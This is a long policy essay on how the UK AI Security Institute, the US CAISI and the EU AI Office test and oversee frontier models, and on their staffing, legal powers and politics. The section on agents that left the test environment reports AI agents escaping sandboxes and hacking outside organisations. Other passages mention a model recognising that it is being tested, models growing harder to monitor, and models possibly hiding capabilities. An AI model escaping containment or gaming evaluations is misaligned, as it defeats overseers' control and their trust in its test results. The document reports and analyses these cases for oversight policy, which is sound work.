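| 22 September | At the UN, Burnham commits the UK to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems |
| 12 October | AISI describes the safety practices it thinks developers need most urgently |
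| 18 November | A committee of MPs lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety |
| 28 November | Burnham questions the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks |
| 29 November | AISI's directors date their letter |
| 30 November | Burnham reads from the letter, sets out four principles and announces a cabinet committee on AI |

The AI Security Institute's letter most likely gave Burnham public grounds for a decision he had already largely made. It arrived on a Sunday, and he had four principles and a cabinet committee by Monday afternoon, too soon for the letter to have produced them. He told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. His office posted its announcement at 3.14 p.m. and the letter about ten minutes later, which looks like a planned release.

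AISI may have persuaded Burnham earlier. The Prime Minister's Office credits his intervention to recent conversations with the institute and company leaders, and Burnham told the committee the same, adding that he had also talked with other heads of government. Recent cyberattacks were also pushing him, and might have made any prime minister want to say something about AI that week. An attack the week before, probably carried out with help from AI, had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

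There is much better evidence that AISI shaped what Burnham said than that it caused him to speak. He used its words and repeated its doubts, and he gave it the job of publishing proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Without AISI, he would have relied more on the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to tell him what their own models could do, so the UK gained by having a second source. But Burnham said people at the companies had also told him intervention was needed, so this episode did not test whether a prime minister would believe AISI over a company that disagreed with it.

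### Access by invitation

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the 18 November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe. If AISI concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release, the company could still release it.

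The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards. This is partly sensible, because companies may give a research partner more access than they would give an inspector. It also leaves AISI with little leverage if companies reduce that access.

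Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but have already objected that the British and American institutes use different methods. The objection is reasonable, but a company could also use it as an excuse to refuse a test. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic could do the same to what AISI publishes.

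A law requiring access would help, but the MPs note that the most advanced models mostly come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company might then accept the condition, delay its British launch or not launch there at all.

Such a condition would also miss models that companies use internally but have not released. The MPs list weak controls on internal use among their ten gaps, and AISI said in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The process the directors described to Burnham, in which AI systems build their successors, happens almost entirely inside the companies. AISI could test every public model and still learn about the most important one late, or from the company's own figures. The letter's figures on how much research AI now does at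 OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies themselves.

Depending on AI companies has not made the AI Security Institute (AISI) timid, at least in what it publishes. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra were unflattering to OpenAI, one of the companies it needs most. But AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to extract an anthrax recipe would help people who want to use one. However, it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether AISI has ever softened or withheld a finding to keep a company's goodwill.

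### A new name, a disappearing department and Leung's move

When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People who cared about those two subjects were definitely worse off. Researchers worried about loss of control faced the risk that "security" would come to mean only hackers and terrorists.

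So far that has not happened. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to Parliament about the institute's work and cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. After the change, AISI's research agenda still listed autonomous systems as a risk, alongside cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons and criminal misuse. The letter to Burnham is largely about keeping control of AI. Irving recalls that the room for useful action in government seemed to shrink for a time, before expanding enormously in 2026, but he does not connect this with the new name.

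AISI's place in government is less settled. It belonged to DSIT, the science department, which the government has decided to close. *Guardrails for growth* came from MPs who now scrutinise a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, though that may be out of date. In practice AISI had moved closer to the Prime Minister, whose office published its letter and who now chairs the cabinet committee on AI. A future prime minister with other interests could let that connection lapse.

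AISI has also lost two of its best-known technical leaders as full-time staff in a single year. Irving is leaving, and at the end of September Leung gave up her full-time posts as the Prime Minister's adviser and AISI's technology chief. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as her reason. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister in due course.

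Leung's two full-time jobs had given AISI unusually direct access to Downing Street. Two months after she left them, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on a Sunday, and he quoted them to Parliament the next day. That suggests the institute has access of its own and not just through her, although she may have helped to arrange it as vice-chair.

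## What happened to the US institute and its safety researchers?

In November 2023, at President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency whose scientists develop measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The British institute dates from the same month, but the US one began much further from the head of government. NIST was a reasonable home for people who wanted to learn how to test AI models, because it had expertise in measurement and companies could work with it without fear, since it did not regulate them.

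In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. According to its unnamed sources, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him directly and her department had rushed him through hiring. The staff feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the AI safety field's money and people. Raimondo announced Christiano as head of AI safety in April.

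VentureBeat had few sources, so the number of people who objected is unclear. The worry was reasonable, because a standards agency is useful only if companies believe its staff have no stake in what it finds, and Christiano had said publicly that AI might well cause a catastrophe. But almost anyone who knows enough to test a model for loss of control will have formed a view on how likely it is.

Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By then, the administration that hired him had left office, the institute had been renamed and at least two directors had left. The article also described the technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds a lot of AI safety work, so this praise should be discounted somewhat.

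### Staff on probation

On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2025, the government's personnel office sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing staff on probation. Probation covers new recruits and some people who recently changed agency or were promoted, and agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) points out that virtually everyone at the institute was on probation because it was so new.

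The personnel office later added a paragraph to the memo saying that it was not directing agencies to fire these people, and the institute survived. Nothing suggests that the memo targeted AI safety. The administration wanted to cut costs, and recent recruits were the easiest people to cut. Any new public body that hires specialists quickly will have the same weakness for its first year or two.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

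CAISI's stated purpose did change with its name. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not among them. A researcher who wanted to work on it could probably have done so under secure deployment, but she would have had to justify the work to her managers as a way of getting AI into use.

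### Collin Burns's first and last week

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and would have been the first director to have done safety research at the companies whose models CAISI tested. He no longer had the job by the end of the week he was due to start. There are two accounts of what happened.

The first appeared on Thursday 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site later corrected its story, which had originally said that Burns would leave CAISI. That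 wording implies that he had already arrived.

The Washington Post's account, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), is harsher. It says Burns started work on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which also draws on the Post, adds that the White House asked him to resign once it realised where he had worked. If so, Commerce hired a director for a sensitive post without making sure the White House knew he had worked at Anthropic, which was obvious from his CV.

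The accounts differ more on who made the decision and why than on timing, since someone in his first week can be both at work and in onboarding. The Post's version better explains the haste, because a department that had simply found a stronger candidate would normally have done so before the first one's start date. But it relies on anonymous sources. Several later reports repeat it, but most trace back to the Post and so add little corroboration.

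Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". According to the Post, Burns lost the job because of this dispute, not because of his opinions about AI safety. That is a discouraging precedent for company researchers considering government jobs. An agency would want them mainly for their experience at the companies, but they cannot control whom their old employer offends after they leave.

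### Chris Fall and the export controls

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so the White House already knew him. He soon faced a test of how much influence CAISI could gain from its technical knowledge.

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) recounted in a letter that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. The senators accepted that there might have been real security concerns, but objected that officials and the company had settled the matter out of public view.

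CAISI is part of the department that gave the order, and it appears to have tested one of the models a few days earlier. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, a guide to who had influence that June, is mostly about Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. It mentions Fall once, as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at the G7.

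CAISI's work may have had more influence at the end of the episode. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in presenting the tests that way, but a favourable finding from a government laboratory would still have made it easier for officials to back down. The pressure to reopen access had come from Bessent and Wiles.

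Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. That may be true, but the department did not call the appointment temporary in its statement to Mitchell when it chose Fall. Raman became acting director while still running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in November.

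### What stopped in June, and what did not

CAISI used to publish many of its findings. In September 2025, for example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and security, and warned about censorship in the DeepSeek models' answers.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that lets companies volunteer their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into practice. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story and describes, as background, growing concern that people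 could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern had some basis, since a detailed public report on models' hacking skills can help an attacker choose which model to use.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) goes further, saying the order shifted evaluation from CAISI to a classified framework run by national-security agencies. There is some basis for this. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, quotes the order's instruction to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced AI models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the arrangement gave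 a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

But the passage Budd quotes covers cyber ability only, and CAISI went on testing. The Journal expected it to continue its evaluations internally, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that it had. It also published again on 23 July, three days after Fall resigned, when NIST's website carried UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So the government created a classified process alongside CAISI's and stopped most of CAISI's publishing, but it did not move all the testing to classified agencies.

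The one known exception was a joint report with the British on a Chinese competitor's model. The public now depends heavily on AISI, in London, for findings about American models. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but outsiders can't tell. This is also a problem for CAISI's researchers, who can no longer point to their results when they look for colleagues, money or their next job.

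### Questions from Congress

Budd was the first of these legislators to complain. On 26 June he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He praised its work on Chinese models and argued that it should work with the NSA. His letter does not mention loss of control. He wanted CAISI's findings because they help American companies compete, but a safety researcher there would probably still have welcomed his support.

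On 3 August the five U.S. Senate Democrats asked six senior officials to say within 30 days which agencies evaluate models and decide on restrictions, what part CAISI and the NSA play, and whether independent experts can take part. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify Burns's removal, the blocked reports and the disappearance from the department's website of details about CAISI's testing agreements with companies. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall as well, but Commerce and the July news reports all describe a resignation.

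Khanna also asked why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to research the subject and publish "as appropriate". The omission from the Kimi K3 report may be innocent, since the way Moonshot hosted the model led evaluators to run only a limited set of cyber tests. But if the wider pattern is as Khanna describes, the halt also stopped work that the administration had asked for, which makes it look more like general caution about publishing than a campaign against safety research.

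### A second new name and a line to the White House

In the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to have resulted from the government-wide change in vocabulary rather than from any view of the centre's work.

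The Associated Press used the new name on 8 November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the connection could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The hopeful view deserves some weight, because the centre's main problem in June was that nobody with power had to listen to it, and in Britain AISI benefited a lot from being close to the prime minister.

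But AISI was also publishing its results, so someone might have noticed if Downing Street had suppressed an unwelcome finding about a model. The American centre has mostly stopped publishing and has no permanent director to resist a request. An informal arrangement may also leave no record of what the White House asked for, so the critics have the better case for now. A permanent director, a larger budget or a return to regular publication would each be a reason to reconsider.

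The centre has been short of money throughout. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that the centre is spending over two years, and reports that the UK figure is almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, and a company in its position might well prefer a stronger testing body with no legal powers to a regulator.

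### What protection would a law give?

No act of Congress requires the centre to exist, so a commerce secretary could abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026, would change that. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the bill's 22 June version.

Under this text the commerce secretary would have to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST and appoint a qualified director. The director would make voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattack and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The centre would have no power to regulate, and no government could use information a company gave the centre to regulate that company's activity. The secretary could hire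 up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the present allocation, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The arrangement would expire after five years.

| Event | Relevant provision | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to staff on probation, 2025 | A duty to maintain the centre, but no job protection for its staff | No, although the department could not have closed the centre |
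| New names, 2025 and 2026 | A name set by statute | Yes, at least officially |
| Burns's removal | Appointment by the commerce secretary, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal | No |
| No permanent director since July 2026 | A three-month deadline that covers only the first appointment | No |
| Halt in publication | Permission for the director to publish evaluations, but no duty | Probably not |
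| CAISI's small part in the export controls | A place for the director in any White House process on AI policy | Perhaps |
| Informal reporting to the White House | A right to send advice directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office | No |

The provision on publication, which is the hardest to judge, leaves the decision to the centre's director, so an instruction from the national cyber director would have had a weaker legal basis than it did in June. But the secretary can dismiss the centre's director at any time, so a director would need unusual courage to rely on that. The centre would also need companies' consent to publish information they had supplied. It is unclear from the text whether this covers the results of tests on a model that a company has lent.

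Transformer argues that the law would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It would be harder to abolish, because a president would need Congress to repeal the law or withhold the money. But the law probably wouldn't insulate the centre from political influence, since nearly everything that happened to it in 2026 happened while it stayed open. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require publication unless officials could give a specific security reason. A president might resist both, and voters could fairly ask why officials they did not elect should be so hard to remove.

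The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the sum to $100 million a year and remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the committee's vote. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

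Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much broader bill. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license the private auditors that frontier companies would have to employ. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would choose the director under this draft as well, so it would have given Burns no more protection. The bill's limits on state AI laws put off most Democrats.

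For safety researchers, the narrower bill's hiring provision might matter most. Fifteen experts would be a large addition to a centre that had little more than 20 staff in late 2025, and the salary limit is well above the federal ceiling for outside experts. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on gaps in the centre's staffing, with any recommendations for filling them through fellowships and temporary assignments. The bill would make the centre easier to join, but a researcher who took one of the 15 posts would have no more protection from dismissal than Burns had.

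## What changes when the host is a regulator with legal powers?

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union's AI Office can test a model without its developer's agreement. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act. National authorities oversee many AI products under the Act, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

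Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. All of them must document their models, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among these risks, alongside cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies informally about compliance. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate and punish them.

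### What the AI Office can make a company do

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer has understated how much its model could help a hacker. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office could use in turn. The Office can first demand the company's documents, including test results. If these are inadequate, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access, which may include source code. If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Office can order better safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market.

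Before the second and third steps, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. The voluntary Seoul commitments that Irving helped to word are not legally binding.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

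A tester at AISI who made the same discovery could tell the developer, warn ministers or publish. Those options can work well with a cooperative company, and the AI Office has yet to show that its stronger powers work. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and says the "simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, so a safety researcher there shares the office's attention with copyright holders.

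### Where safety specialists come in

The most direct way into a regulator is a staff job. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Early recruits to the unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two people moved the other way, from Brussels to AISI, in 2025.

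The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them when enforcement began, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expected to add about 40 in 2027. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants strict enforcement, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

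The new posts may not all be created, because they depend on the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises for specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and loss of control, which closely matches what safety researchers do. But the contracts are for one year at first, and only EU citizens can apply. In 2025 Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, and a hiring process so slow that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. AISI can hire nearly any nationality and has had more money, so a British or American researcher who wants to work for a government in Europe will usually end up in London.

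A researcher who wants to stay at a university can join the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model, and the office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on catastrophic risks for many years. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a separate post that had stayed empty for a long time after applications closed in December 2024.

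The AI Office can also pay outsiders to design or run tests. A French safety nonprofit, for example, is helping it develop tests for harmful manipulation. This means the office doesn't have to create a permanent post, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many of the qualified ones will also have worked for AI companies, or hope to.

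### One rule in the Code of Practice

Outside experts probably had their greatest influence before the AI Office had enforcement powers. Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, independent experts, most of them academics, chaired the groups that drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet their duties. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs were not Commission staff, but for most of a year they decided what went into each draft, which gave them more influence than most embedded researchers ever have.

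The code's rule on outside testing shows the extent of that influence. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but does not require outside participation. The code's first draft, in November 2024, asked companies to ensure enough testing by independent experts before release. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, was still complaining about the burden of external assessments after the third draft in March 2025.

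In the final text, companies must still use qualified outside evaluators, a requirement the experts secured even though legislators had not written it into the Act. A company can skip the evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it started looking early and could not find anyone qualified. CCIA Europe's complaint may have helped secure these exceptions, but the scarcity of evaluators could also explain the second, since some companies might otherwise be unable to comply.

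The first exception matters more in practice. A company judges for itself that two models are similarly safe, and someone at the AI Office has to know enough to challenge that judgement. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Meta had refused. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more questions, so a weak exception in the code could reduce scrutiny of the companies that most need it.

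Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting also did business with AI companies, and that developers had workshops with the chairs which other participants did not get. The Commission has presented the process as open, because about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and it required the chairs to have no financial interests in the companies. Those are decent safeguards for the chairs, but they do much less to address the complaint about the consultancies, which could affect a draft through the way they summarised the comments.

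### Agents that left the test environment

The AI Office's first serious cases came from tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests the companies were legally required to answer. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

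The later questions were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem AISI's staff had written about that year.

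On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

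A formal investigation may fail because the EU AI Act excludes some work done before release. Under Recital 25, which explains how to read the Act's rules, the Act does not cover models built solely for scientific research. Nor does it cover product testing before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Commission gives companies the same guidance about work before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped during development.

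An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison is a reason to want the law to apply, but not evidence that it does, because the exemption depends on what the company has done with the model, not on who was harmed.

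The Commission might do better with two other arguments. The first, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, which shifts attention from the test to how the company prepared for it. The second is that a company puts a model into service when it starts using it for its own business. If OpenAI's engineers already relied on the model for everyday coding when it escaped, it had arguably left the exempt stage before anyone outside the company could buy it.

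If Scannell is right, the AI Office has no more access than AISI to models that companies use only for research and testing, and only a change in the law would give the Office more. AISI's directors were most worried about these models when they wrote to Burnham.

### How many experts does a regulator need?

Much of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three nonprofits and several researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, such as evaluation results and computing power.

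Suppose a company states that its agents run in a sealed environment. A lawyer can confirm that the company has a containment policy and that the right person signed it, but an engineer would ask for the network logs, look for earlier escape attempts, and check whether anyone read the alerts. Test results need the same skepticism, especially when the model identifies the situation as a possible test, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did at AISI.

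Someone trying to save money could argue that only the few senior people who decide which companies to investigate and what to order need this rare knowledge, and that lawyers and case managers can do the rest. The Commission's recruitment partly supports this view, since three of the four kinds of job it advertised in 2026 were legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. A small group of experts would also be easier to pay properly.

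The strength of the reply depends on whether the AI Office reads companies' evidence or tests it. As an illustration, ten developers might each release four advanced models a year, and each specialist might work 44 weeks.

| Task | Work per model | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's evidence on all 40 models | 6 weeks | 5 to 6 |
| Repeat the main tests on all 40 | 40 weeks | about 36 |
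| Read everything, but test only one model in four | 6 weeks, plus 40 for each model tested | about 15 |

A handful of experts can read everything, but they would have to trust the companies' tests. Repeating every test would occupy nearly the whole safety unit. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing advanced AI roughly the way the US certifies aircraft. Its regulator would check a company's experiments before allowing each release, so it would have to come closer to repeating every test. The paper argues that this system would narrow the gap between what companies and the government know. The EU has no approval step, so the AI Office can choose its cases.

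Choosing them well also takes technical skill that senior officials cannot supply alone, because they mostly see cases that someone below them has already found suspicious. Fifteen is also too low, because few people can judge both a biological-weapons test and a containment failure. Even so, an office with more than 40 people in its safety unit could plausibly do this work now, if enough of them know how advanced models are trained and tested. Many of its specialists come from cybersecurity, which prepares them well to investigate an escape but less well to decide whether a model is hiding what it can do.

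## What happens when safety researchers work with defence and security agencies?

The AI Office has no power over military AI because the EU AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The British and American institutes can test a model that an army wants to buy, but they do not decide how the army uses it. Researchers who want to influence that decision have to work for defence agencies or closely with them.

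Defence and security agencies have a lot to offer safety researchers, starting with money. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Any one of these contracts, if paid in full, would cover CAISI's 2026 budget for more than a decade (CAISI is the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI). Defence agencies also have classified networks and secure buildings, where researchers can study attacks that would be too dangerous to publish, and they decide which systems soldiers may use and for what purposes.

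Defence and security agencies also know how to test machines that can kill people when they fail. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes how armed forces try out a new technology in war games, simulations and technical assessments, then in exercises with live forces, and keep checking it after it enters service. Nuclear engineers developed formal methods for deciding how much risk a technology may impose on the public. Few AI safety researchers have that kind of experience.

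### A research programme at ARIA

DARPA, the Pentagon's best-known research agency, gives each programme manager a budget, a few years and wide freedom to choose projects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is civilian but works much the same way. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme launched by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years on ways to give AI mathematical guarantees.

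Suppose ARIA wants an AI system to control part of an electricity grid. People write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the extra risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI then has to produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. People don't have to trust the AI, because a false proof fails the check, but they do have to trust the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that two power lines share a pylon, the grid can still black out even though the proof is correct.

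The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use successful demonstrations to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that software with mathematical proofs of its security had already held up under sustained attack in DARPA's HACMS programme, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew too fast as systems got larger, and ARIA hoped AI could take it over. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

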